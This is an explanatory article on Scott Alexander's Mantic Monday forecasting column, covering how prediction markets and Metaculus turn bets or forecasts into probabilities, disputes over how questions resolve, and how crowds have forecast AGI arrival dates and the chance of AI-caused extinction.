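# Scott Alexander's "Mantic Monday" and the dispute over what prediction markets say about AI

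## What is Mantic Monday, and how do the sites it follows produce a probability?

Mantic Monday is a column about forecasting by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It began in February 2021. Each edition reports what crowds of forecasters on several websites expect to happen in elections, wars, epidemics and technology, and comments on whether their numbers make sense. The column has repeatedly covered forecasts about artificial intelligence, including when AI will match people at most intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and the chance that AI will end in catastrophe. Alexander, his readers, forecasters and critics disagree about how much weight such numbers deserve. That depends partly on how the numbers are produced, and the sites use different methods.

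### The column

The first edition, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday*, took its name from the forecasting site Metaculus and covered the coronavirus pandemic. Alexander wanted to raise awareness of prediction markets, which are sites where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. He knew of only three at the time, counting Metaculus (which has no trading), and thought none lived up to its potential. Later that month, in an edition that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) also carried, he widened the coverage and changed the name to *Mantic Monday*, using an obscure word for "oracular".

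An edition usually opens with a few short essays, on topics such as a new study of forecasting or a dispute over a market. A section called "This Month In The Markets" follows, with graphs from several sites and brief comments on each, and then some links. Alexander spends much of his commentary comparing sites. In *Mantic Monday: Groundhog Day* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026), he looked at two questions on whether observers would judge the coming US midterm elections free and fair. On Manifold, 25 forecasters put the chance of a negative verdict at 41%, while Metaculus users put the chance of a positive one at 92%. He noted that, under its rules, the Metaculus question could still count as a Yes if observers noted only isolated problems.

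Mantic Monday has a loose schedule. It came out roughly weekly at first, but by February 2024 Alexander was calling it monthly, in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) shows two editions in 2026 by mid-April, one in January and one in March. Since then his forecasting pieces have tended to appear as separate essays, such as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* in July.

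### From a price to a probability

Two of the sites the column follows, Polymarket and Kalshi, use real money. A contract there pays $1 if, for example, a given party wins an election, and nothing if it loses. Suppose the contract trades at 30 cents. A trader who thinks the party has a 50% chance of winning expects each contract to pay 50 cents on average, so they expect a profit of 20 cents from buying at 30. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% would rather buy a contract on the party losing, which costs 70 cents and which they expect to pay 90 on average. The first trader's buying pushes the price up, and the second trader's pushes it down. Only someone who puts the chance at exactly 30% has no reason to trade, so people read the price as a probability of 30%.

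Alexander set out this reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ*, his fullest case for the markets. The site funds the dollar payout by pairing a person willing to pay 30 cents for "win" with a person willing to pay 70 cents for "lose". Whoever is right takes the whole dollar.

The argument holds only when traders can profit enough from correcting a wrong price, and the FAQ gives cases where they can't. PredictIt, an older American site, capped each bet at $850 under a deal with regulators. Its prices slightly favored Republicans, and Alexander made a few hundred dollars from this bias every election year. He estimated that removing the bias would take more like $85,000, so it persisted. Errors can also persist when a question takes a long time to resolve. A trader who can earn 5% a year in the stock market will not lock money up for a year to fix a 4% error, and the problem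 is far worse for a question about AGI in 2050.

Manifold uses the same kind of trading with play money called mana. Alexander, an early funder of the company, once tried to distort a market on whether Manifold's founder Austin Chen would face a felony charge. He spent 200 mana to push the price from 5% to 95%, and within an hour other users had brought it back to 5%. This suggests that play-money markets can correct crude errors, but Alexander doubts that people will do much hard research for play money. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, disagrees. He has worked on prediction markets for 25 years, and says that an experiment he ran more than 20 years ago disproved the idea that they need real stakes.

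Metaculus has no trading and does not describe itself as a prediction market. Users enter a probability with a slider, and the site publishes the median as the "community prediction", giving recent forecasts more weight. In an example from its guide, three people enter 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%, midway between the remaining two. A single wild guess moves a median very little, and users can't buy more influence, whereas one wealthy and confident trader can shift a market's price.

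Metaculus encourages users to forecast honestly by scoring them. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that the score uses the logarithm of the probability a user gave to the actual outcome, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. If a user believes an event is 80% likely, entering 80% earns 28 points on average, while entering 70% earns 24, 90% earns 21 and 99% loses 34. Users therefore do best on average by entering the probability they believe. In return for forecasting, they get places on leaderboards, cash prizes in some tournaments and, according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, the satisfaction of being right and adding to a public resource.

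Researchers often prefer the simpler Brier score for comparing sites. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If a forecaster says 30% on many questions and 30% of those events happen, the average score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which looks poor even though nobody could have done better without knowing more.

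So a Brier score reflects how hard the questions were as well as how good the forecaster was. Alexander made the same point about scores in general in early 2021, when the journalist Matthew Yglesias published numerical predictions for the year. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that anyone can score well by predicting each day that the sun will rise. A fair comparison requires both forecasters to answer the same questions.

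### Who decides what happened

Before anyone can win a bet or receive a score, someone has to decide whether the event happened. They do this using written rules called resolution criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract. On Metaculus, only administrators can apply these rules. They declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, and annul it if its wording doesn't cover what happened. In both cases, nobody receives a score.

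On Manifold, the person who wrote a question normally decides how it resolves, so traders have to account for that person's judgment and honesty. Alexander thought traders put the risk of a well-known creator cheating below 1%.

Kalshi's staff decide how its markets settle. They can be very literal, judging by a case in the January 2026 edition, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls*. A market on the audience size for the 2025 Oscars was to settle when a major news source published the figure. The *New York Times* published a preliminary number within minutes and a higher, correct one the next day, and Kalshi paid out based on the preliminary number.

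Polymarket refers disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins on an answer. Those on the losing side forfeit coins to those on the winning side, so each voter wants to be in the majority, and the true answer is the easiest one for them to coordinate on. If someone buys many coins to force through a false ruling, other holders can profit by outvoting them. Holders also have a longer-term reason to vote truthfully, because the coin loses value if people stop trusting the process.

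Alexander thought this usually works, but he knew of one clear breakdown. The incentive to join the majority worked as designed and led voters to the wrong answer. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States pushed for a Yes ruling while few voters were paying attention and Polymarket's employees were out of the office. An employee recommended No with two minutes left. That was too late to change the result, so the company switched its recommendation to Yes, and Yes won with 99%.

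Honest disagreement over words is more common. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had vowed not to wear a suit until the war ended, and Polymarket traders bet over $100 million on whether he would wear one in a given month. He came to the Pope's funeral in a smart jacket. Most news organisations declined to call it a suit, and the UMA voters ruled No. Over the following months he wore more clothes of this kind, and the press began to call them suits. The news coverage now conflicted with the voters' earlier ruling, and they changed sides several times before settling on No. A menswear writer told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, though most people would not think of it as one. Traders who bet Yes because they correctly expected Zelensky to swap his fatigues for tailored clothes lost their money.

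A price of 30% therefore means a 30% chance that a particular judge will decide the market's written criteria have been met. This hardly differs from the chance of the event itself when the event is an election, but it can differ a great deal when the event is vaguer, and "human-level AI" is vaguer than "a suit". Alexander was forgiving about this in January 2026, when he wrote that no set of rules can cover every possible state of the world. By November he was less patient, and complained in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) that markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and keep surprising people with their resolution criteria.

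### What Alexander wants from forecasts

Alexander's interest starts from a complaint that pundits who wrongly announced before the Iraq War that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction went on being treated as authorities. Probabilities let people keep a record of who was right. They are also quicker to use than most reporting. In a July 2021 edition on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, for example, Alexander compared an article telling readers not to panic about a monkeypox case with Polymarket's 22% chance that it would spread, and preferred the Polymarket figure.

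The FAQ goes further, claiming that markets in ideal conditions are "accurate" and "canonical". Accurate means at least as good, over time, as any other source. If the statistician Nate Silver were consistently better than the market, anyone could get rich by betting on his forecasts, and those bets would move the price to match them. Canonical means that everyone ends up with the same figure, including people who distrust each other's experts. Suppose a Republican market gave the Democrats a 10% chance of winning and a Democratic market gave the Republicans 10%. A trader could bet on both parties for a total of 20 cents and be sure of collecting a dollar, and people would keep doing so until the prices agreed. Alexander hoped that such figures would help with what he called the "crisis of trust" in experts, government and the media.

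By February 2024 he had come to see the biggest advantage of prediction markets as not necessarily accuracy but "trust and canonicity". He was comparing them with a forecasting AI owned by a single company, which might be just as accurate but which outsiders would have to take on faith. But accuracy and trust are harder to separate than this suggests. People have reason to trust a market over an expert because anyone who knew better could profit, and on many of the sites they can't profit, or can't profit by much.

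A month earlier he had described an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024). In a contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the odds were 50-50 on Metaculus and PredictIt, but Biden was ahead on Manifold and Trump was ahead on Polymarket. He remarked that this shouldn't really be possible, and explained that each site attracts a different crowd with different sympathies. The gap could persist because nobody can lock in a profit between a site that pays in mana and one that pays in dollars, and because US law barred Americans from Polymarket.

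### Markets against forecasting sites

Alexander says that his "allegiance has always been to forecasting in general" and that prediction markets are one flashy kind of it. He has accordingly reported results unfavorable to prediction markets.

Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023), on Astral Codex Ten, covered *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, a comparison by Nikos Bosse, who then worked for Metaculus. Bosse took 64 yes-or-no questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold and scored both sites over the same period, averaging across time so that early forecasts counted too. Metaculus had the better mean Brier score, 0.084 to Manifold's 0.107, and did better on 48 of the 64 questions. The square roots of those mean scores give a typical miss of about 29 percentage points on Metaculus and 33 on Manifold.

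The gap on these questions is too consistent to attribute to luck, but it is weaker evidence about markets in general. All 64 questions came from Metaculus and suited its users' interests. Many concerned the war in Ukraine, so they were not independent tests. Alexander objected that far more people forecast on Metaculus and that Bosse had not controlled for the number of forecasters. Bosse did plot the numbers and saw no clear sign that more forecasts meant better ones, though he allowed that Manifold might have beaten Metaculus with a similar number of forecasters. He added that an ambitious Manifold user should write a bot to trade on the Metaculus number. The FAQ makes the same argument about Nate Silver, but here the easy profit was still available, perhaps because it was in mana.

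The real-money markets had not done better at forecasting the 2022 US midterm elections. Jeremiah Johnson had ranked forecasters on those elections in an *Asterisk* magazine article, to which the January 2024 edition replied. Metaculus beat FiveThirtyEight, the site that Silver founded and the usual standard for election forecasts. Manifold came close behind, and the two real-money markets finished fourth and sixth. Johnson also noted that long after the media had called the 2020 election for Biden, PredictIt still showed about a 9% chance of a Trump landslide that no legal challenge could have produced. He blamed people who bet on the candidate they support, and fees, delays and betting limits that made it pointless for better-informed traders to take the other side.

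Alexander accepted nearly all of it. He took comfort from Manifold, because its crowd was almost as good as Silver and would answer questions on any subject. He compared the real-money sites to solar power in 1990, which was also worse than the alternatives, and argued that larger markets would resist bias in a way that other methods cannot. He later added a note that the analyst Maxim Lott considered the poor showing specific to 2022, with markets and FiveThirtyEight level overall. Lott has a good point, since races held on one night tend to share the same polling error, which makes a ranking based on them closer to one test than to dozens. Alexander's prediction that markets would improve with size could not be tested until they grew. By January 2026 monthly trading had gone from millions of dollars to billions, and Alexander was disappointed for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

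## Can a crowd forecast when AGI will arrive?

In April 2022, Metaculus users moved their forecast for a modest form of general AI about ten years earlier in a single week, to 2033. The community prediction had been in the 2040s for about a year. In *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), Alexander called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history, and added that the date had also stood at 2033 at one point in 2020.

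The question was Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its rules. A single system must pass four tests, all of which a typical college-educated person could manage:

- It reliably passes a Turing test of the type that would win the silver Loebner Prize, an award for a program that judges cannot tell from a person in typed conversation.
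- It scores at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences where the reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the full mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen alone and explores all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

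The system must also be "unified", meaning, for instance, that it can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects it sees in the game. This rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialized programs. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system, or when its developers credibly say they have one. If people disagree, the user who wrote the question, Anthony, votes with two AI experts he chooses.

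### News or panic

Alexander offered two explanations for the drop. One was that forecasters were reacting to real news. OpenAI had just released the image generator DALL-E 2, and Google had announced a powerful language model called PaLM. The Chinchilla paper had also suggested that developers could train better models with the same computing power. But Alexander could think of four or five equally exciting results from the past decade, and he found it strange that these had halved the forecast time to AGI.

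His other explanation was social. Many of the people who forecast AI on Metaculus read Less Wrong, a forum where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a post on April 1 about "death with dignity". In it, he wrote that he now expected AI to kill everyone, probably fairly soon. The post contained little new about dates, but it frightened people. An earlier Less Wrong debate between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already moved a Metaculus question by a few percent. Alexander worried about an information cascade, in which people in a close-knit group adopt a view because others hold it. He included himself among the "kind of panicky" and did not decide between the explanations.

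A cascade matters because a median cancels out individual mistakes only if people make different ones. One of Alexander's readers argued that if the forecasters shared a forum and its assumptions, their forecast was hardly the wisdom of crowds, and asked why nobody had put the question to superforecasters. Another replied that people who forecast for points choose subjects they already like, so Less Wrong readers dominate the AI questions.

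A third reader thought the bar was too low for the date to mean much. He sketched a system in which a small neural network routes each input to an existing program, with OpenAI's GPT-3 handling the conversation and exam questions and a game-playing program handling Montezuma's Revenge. GPT-3 could also answer the questions meant to show that the system was unified. The system would be only slightly more impressive than its parts. He then spent ten minutes teaching GPT-3 to write out sums for a calculator, which let it solve word problems it had been getting wrong.

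### Yudkowsky against the forecasters

Yudkowsky saw the drop as support for his own view. He wrote on Facebook that he had spent his life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had jumped to six years earlier. He wondered whether a forecast of Metaculus's estimate in three years might be saner. In May the predicted date moved earlier by about five more years, after Google DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat and play Atari games. Yudkowsky said Gato hadn't changed his mind at all.

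In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the forecaster Jotto999 compared Eliezer Yudkowsky to a pundit who keeps warning of a recession whose timing nobody can predict, then takes credit whenever the market falls. A real track record needs forecasts that are made in advance, clear enough to settle, stated as probabilities and numerous enough to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had not published such forecasts. He had said he avoided naming years because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions, though he conceded that his behavior implied a median estimate well before 2050. Jotto999 replied that people get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that forecasting AI three years ahead would at least show whether Yudkowsky was any good at it.

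Yudkowsky answered that his April remark had implicitly predicted another fall within three years, and that the fall had come within a month. A commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if the date hadn't fallen, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another user, artifex, thought that most Metaculus forecasters would have made the same prediction, because the dates are so volatile. To illustrate, artifex gave an 80% chance that the date on Metaculus's harder AGI question would fall by five years within three years, and an 85% chance that it would rise by five. Both soon happened, as the date rose from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 in September and later fell back to 2038.

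Others thought Jotto999 was asking too much. One argued that a person can believe Metaculus is wrong about one unusually hard question without claiming to beat it in general. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario project, said he trusted his own AGI forecasts over the typical Metaculus user's but expected to do worse on most other subjects. He agreed with Yudkowsky that Gato should have surprised nobody, since it combined components that researchers had already published. But he also thought outsiders could reasonably defer to Metaculus over either of them. I think this is about right, because a good record on elections would be weak evidence of who is right on AGI, and neither side had a record on AGI.

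Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement that could be scored. Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave 16%. Systems from two companies reached that standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky's probability was twice Christiano's, the result is two-to-one evidence in his favor. If no system had succeeded, the evidence would have favored Christiano by only 92 to 84. Christiano had warned that the result would be mostly noise.

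The most direct evidence of why the Metaculus date moved came from David Johnston, who had forecast on the question and commented under Jotto999's post. His own date had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 because of Gato. He had doubted that researchers would ever care enough about combining language with game-playing to build one system for both, and Gato was such a system. His doubt was about what researchers would choose to build rather than how capable AI would become. He added that he also defers somewhat to the community.

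### When a predictable shift is a mistake

Yudkowsky's complaint rests on a common idea about rational belief, that if you know your probability will be higher next month, you should raise it today. On this view, a good forecaster's probabilities should look like a random walk. Gregory Lewis argued against this in *Rational predictions often update predictably* (May 2022). Alexander linked to the post in June and said it corrected a mistake he had made a few months earlier.

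A rational forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts you expect to hold later, but it can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose you give a politician a 60% chance of re-election. You probably expect the next piece of news to favor him, since you think he is likely to win. There might be a two-thirds chance that you will soon be at 63% and a one-third chance that you will be at 54%. The average is still 60%, though a rise is twice as likely as a fall.

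Dates can behave the same way. Suppose AGI has a constant 6.7% chance of arriving each year. The chance of going ten years without it is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so at the start of 2022 the median arrival date is the start of 2032. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2022, the median moves to the start of 2033, still ten years away, because the yearly chance hasn't changed. A forecaster can be 93% sure in advance that this will happen.

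Moving the forecast to 2033 now would still be a mistake, because there is a 7% chance that AGI arrives that year. The possible changes cancel out exactly if we use the average arrival time, which is about 14.4 years away. It has a 93% chance of moving one year later and a 7% chance of moving about 14 years earlier. If forecasters are unsure of the yearly chance, they should move the date later by more than a year for each year without AGI, because each one is evidence that the chance is low.

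The passage of time alone therefore pushes the forecast dates later, but in 2022 they moved earlier. A move earlier can also be predictable. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that progress is fast and AGI arrives in 2030, and a 40% chance that it is slow and AGI arrives in 2060. The average date is 2042. News that settled whether progress is fast or slow would probably move the forecast 12 years earlier, but it might move it 18 years later.

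Lewis also showed why it proves little when a crowd keeps moving toward someone's forecast. If a crowd rightly gives ten events a 90% chance each, and nine happen, someone who said 99% for all ten will see the crowd move their way nine times. But their average Brier score will be 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the score penalizes the one miss so heavily. Finding out whether a crowd is too slow would require scoring its forecasts on many questions. Still, the forecast fell sharply twice within about a month, after results that Alexander thought no more exciting than earlier ones. That looks more like a crowd that had underrated steady progress than one that had already allowed for it.

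### Where the dates went

Metaculus users kept shortening their forecasts of the wait for weakly general AI, and by March 2023 they expected it in about two years. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus forecast was 18 October 2025. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the one from early 2020. Both dates passed with the Metaculus question still open.

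The harder question is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). In the wording that Manifold copied for its own market, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, while judges try to expose it as a machine. According to Longterm Wiki, it also needs robotic skills and high scores on MMLU, which has exam questions across many subjects, and APPS, which has programming problems. The robotics task is to assemble a model car.

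| Community prediction | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The forecast date for weakly general AI moved back almost 14 months in the 11 months from July 2025 to June 2026. This is close to what we would expect from Lewis's argument when little happens to change anyone's mind. Forecasters thought the system was about two years away in 2023, and again in 2025 and mid-2026. Repeating the same estimate is weak evidence against them. If the median wait was two years in March 2023 and the chance of the system arriving was the same each year, there was about a one-in-three chance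 that it would still not have arrived by June 2026.

The forecast date for general AI moved back three years from April 2030 during 2025, then returned to April 2030 by December 2026. The ranges are also wide. When the median was November 2030, forecasters put a 25% chance on a date before late March 2028 and another 25% on one after October 2036.

The weak question has stayed open partly because it combines such different tests. SAT mathematics and Winograd schemas no longer pose much difficulty for leading models. A trader on the Manifold market bet No because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. General-purpose models can now finish long games, but slowly. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon Red for the first time in May, in about 112,000 steps. Learning Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours is a different test,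 and AI companies have little commercial reason to attempt it. The Loebner contest has not run since 2019, so someone would also have to set up a comparable Turing test. Johnston worried in 2022 that a system might be able to do all this long before anyone bothered to show it, and that worry seems justified.

Other sites define AGI differently. Manifold's *AGI When?* uses a high-quality Turing test, and a commenter there noticed that Manifold and Metaculus at one point both had forecasts of 2030, but for different definitions of AGI. Nathan Young, a forecaster who also commented there, has built a dashboard that combines several AGI timelines. It helps show whether the forecasts move together, but their average isn't a forecast of any particular event.

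### The record on AI questions

Nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet, so the next best evidence is Metaculus's record on AI questions that have resolved. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) compares the site's forecasts with a simple rule that uses only how earlier questions in the same category resolved. If three of the first ten resolved Yes, the rule gives the next one a probability of (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 33%. On AI questions, the rule's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.248, about the same as always answering 50%, while Metaculus scored 0.160. Alexander reported this in Astral Codex Ten as an answer to people who say AI is impossible to predict, but noted that Metaculus's advantage was smaller on AI than on other subjects.

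A score of 0.160 corresponds to a typical miss of 40 percentage points, compared with 50 for someone who always answers 50%. That score is for the "Metaculus prediction", which gave extra weight to the site's best forecasters. The AGI dates come from the plain community prediction, which had a worse record, though the samples are very small. On the 21 AI questions that could be scored six months before they resolved, the Metaculus prediction averaged 0.119 and the community prediction 0.240. On the 13 that could be scored a year ahead, the community prediction averaged 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

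Metaculus reviewed its own AI record and rejected the claim that it was "near chance". It argued that the claim required either picking a small subset of questions or treating a Brier score of 0.207 as equivalent to a coin flip. Metaculus also found that its users did considerably better on questions asking for a number or date, which are more relevant to forecasting AGI, and that their advantage over spreading probability evenly across the allowed range was very unlikely to be luck. But an even spread is easy to beat when the range includes values nobody takes seriously, and the AGI questions run to about 2200.

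It is also unclear whether forecasts become steadily less accurate as events become more distant. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous analyst niplav (2020) studied about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, another site where people record probabilities. On any one question, forecasts generally improved as the answer approached. But long-running questions did not get worse forecasts than short ones, and the correlations between accuracy and distance were close to zero. One plausible reason is that people ask different things about the far future, including whether some unlikely change will happen, and "no" is often a safe answer.

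None of those forecasts looked more than ten years ahead. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found very few public sources with forecasts made more than a year ahead. When *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* appeared, only eight resolved Metaculus questions had been open long enough to score forecasts made five years before they resolved. There was almost no record of comparable forecasts by which to judge the 2022 forecasts of AGI in the 2030s and 2040s.

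Jotto999's suggestion of testing people on shorter-term AI questions has since been partly tried. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 performed about as well as those who expected it later. People with longer timelines tended to predict slower progress on benchmarks. But someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think benchmarks are weak evidence about AGI, so a year of good forecasts may not settle which group is right.

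### The Musk–Marcus tasks

A bet proposed in 2022 gives another check on the crowd, with more concrete tasks. Elon Musk had said that AGI might arrive before 2029, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered to bet against it. Marcus listed five things he thought AI would not be able to do by then, and said he would lose if it managed three:

- read a new novel and answer complicated questions about it
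- do the same for a film
- work as a cook in a kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify

Matthew Barnett put all five on Metaculus, and in June 2022 the forecasts implied that Musk would probably win. Musk had not accepted the bet, and Alexander said that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make money by taking his place.

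As of late 2026, that judgment looks good. Leading models can read and discuss an entire novel and answer questions about long videos. They write programs of well over 10,000 lines, though even professional programmers seldom meet the "bug-free" standard. They also translate difficult proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A strict judge could still dispute whether they can translate "arbitrary" proofs, or find a film that confuses a model, but Musk's side needs only three tasks and has until 2029. Cooking is the clearest failure, since no company has publicly shown a robot that can do a cook's job in an ordinary kitchen.

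## Can forecasts put a number on AI catastrophe?

In January 2024, Alexander pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that two Metaculus forecasts could not both be right. Forecasters gave an 11% chance to "Paperclipalypse", a future in which AI wipes out humanity, which Alexander took to mean extinction before 2050. On another question, the forecast for human extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1.5%. That question also covers extinction before 2050, so if the 11% was right, the 1.5% was far too low.

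### Five worlds

The 11% came from a question about five possible futures, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak had described in a blog post. In a later copy of Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), with 230 forecasters, Paperclipalypse had risen to 16.5%. Manifold users made at least two small markets on the same five worlds. Paperclipalypse stood at 7% in Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and at 30% in Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?*

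| World | What happens | Metaculus | Manifold, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world* | Manifold, *Which AI future* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI disappoints, as nuclear power did | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | AI changes as much as the industrial revolution did, and remains a tool | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | Similar technology, but it brings surveillance, job losses and inequality | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
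| Singularia | Superintelligent AIs act as benevolent gods | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | Superintelligent AIs cause human extinction | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

The two Manifold crowds nearly agreed on how likely AI is to become an independent superintelligent power, but disagreed about whether such an AI would be kind. Singularia and Paperclipalypse add up to 45% in one market and 49% in the other.

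Alexander guessed that the two Metaculus forecasts differed because different groups had made them. One of his readers found another explanation in the rules. If the five-worlds question is still unsettled by 2050, a panel will vote for the world closest to the real one. An AI disaster that killed half of humanity might then count as Paperclipalypse, whereas the extinction question requires everyone to die. This explanation is plausible because a panel can only meet if somebody survives. But for the wording to explain the whole gap, forecasters would have to think a partial Paperclipalypse at least six times as likely as a complete one, so Alexander's guess probably explains some of it too.

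### Betting on the end of the world

Another reader of Astral Codex Ten asked why anyone would bet on Paperclipalypse, since they wouldn't be around to collect. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 20%, and a contract that pays $1 on extinction costs only 5 cents. The buyer still loses 5 cents if humanity survives and can't spend the dollar if it doesn't. Someone who pays 95 cents to bet on survival gets a dollar in every future in which they are alive. Traders who only want a profit will therefore bet on survival, pushing the extinction contract's price toward zero whatever the true risk is.

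A reader replied that a bet could work if the skeptic paid first. The believer would take the money now and repay a larger sum, adjusted for inflation, if the world still existed on an agreed date. Suppose the believer gets $100 now and owes $200 in ten years. At 4% interest, $100 would grow to $148 by then. A 74% chance of repaying $200 costs the same on average as repaying $148 for certain, so believers should accept only if they put the risk above 26%. Someone then asked what would happen if the believer couldn't pay. Putting the money in escrow would solve that, but then the believer couldn't spend it before the end, which was the purpose of paying early.

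One reader proposed that Metaculus give users a monthly allowance of play money, let them bet future allowances, and let them trade present currency for future currency. If $10 today bought $100 in 2050, a user could make a $100 bet on 2050 by tying up only $10. Someone else objected to the whole idea of compensating for inflation, which would be infinite after Paperclipalypse because no payment could be worth anything. Another reader replied that this wouldn't matter to someone who expected the catastrophe and had already received the money. But the objection does apply to the discounted currency, which would make long bets cheaper but wouldn't pay the winner until 2050.

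Metaculus has no betting, and a commenter who seemed to speak for the site said it simply encourages users to give their true beliefs on questions like extinction. It has to rely on encouragement because scores, like payouts, can't reward a correct forecast of extinction if everyone is dead. Some users have joked about entering low probabilities for this reason.

Interest distorts long bets even when the winners will be alive to collect. At 4% a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. Suppose a survivable disaster has a 5% chance of happening within ten years, but its market price is 20%. A trader can bet against it by paying 80 cents for a contract with a 95% chance of paying a dollar. That contract is worth only about 64 cents today, so the trader does better by leaving the money in the bank. Betting against the disaster becomes worthwhile only if the market price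 is above 36%. Interest can therefore leave the price of an unlikely event too high, while the price of extinction is too low because nobody would be alive to collect.

The two Manifold copies of the five-worlds question settle in 2150, and a dollar paid then is worth less than a cent today. One copy's creator wrote that even 2050 was too late for profit-seeking bets, and the other's creator called it as much an opinion poll as a market. When a user asked why anyone would bet Yes, another answered that the perceived probability might rise.

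Yudkowsky created a Manifold market that asks whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, but the site will cancel it in 2027 and return the stakes. He designed it so that traders can profit before then by selling to someone more worried. In early 2025 the price was 13%, compared with 5% on an ordinary market about the same event. The payoff problem would produce a gap in this direction, but Yudkowsky's followers may also have been more likely to find his market. Traders in his market also have to forecast each other's opinions, which may have little to do with the risk.

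### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get better answers by selecting forecasters and having them debate each other. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose studies led to the term "superforecaster", was one of the organizers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right. On questions that nobody could settle for decades, the Institute rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say, so they could receive the reward within their lifetimes.

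The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, which Alexander rounded to 0.4%. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

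Alexander, who was much more worried than the superforecasters, wrote that the study could have been designed to make him sweat. He suggested that many participants had not met the arguments about AI extinction before. Several participants replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. One said he wasn't a superforecaster but believed the organizers had counted him as one. He recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that one member thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. A biology expert reported copying other people's answers on AI and struggling to explain the biological risks, partly because of rules against sharing dangerous information. Another participant agreed that the discussion was shallow but blamed the worried side, because he thought most of them had only a surface-level understanding of machine learning. Someone who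 dropped out said that being asked about some 60 possible causes of extinction felt like a push poll, a survey designed to sway the people who answer it.

These are the recollections of a few people who chose to comment, and those people disagree about which side was ill-informed. But their recollections are a reason to doubt that every forecast in the median reflected months of thought about AI.

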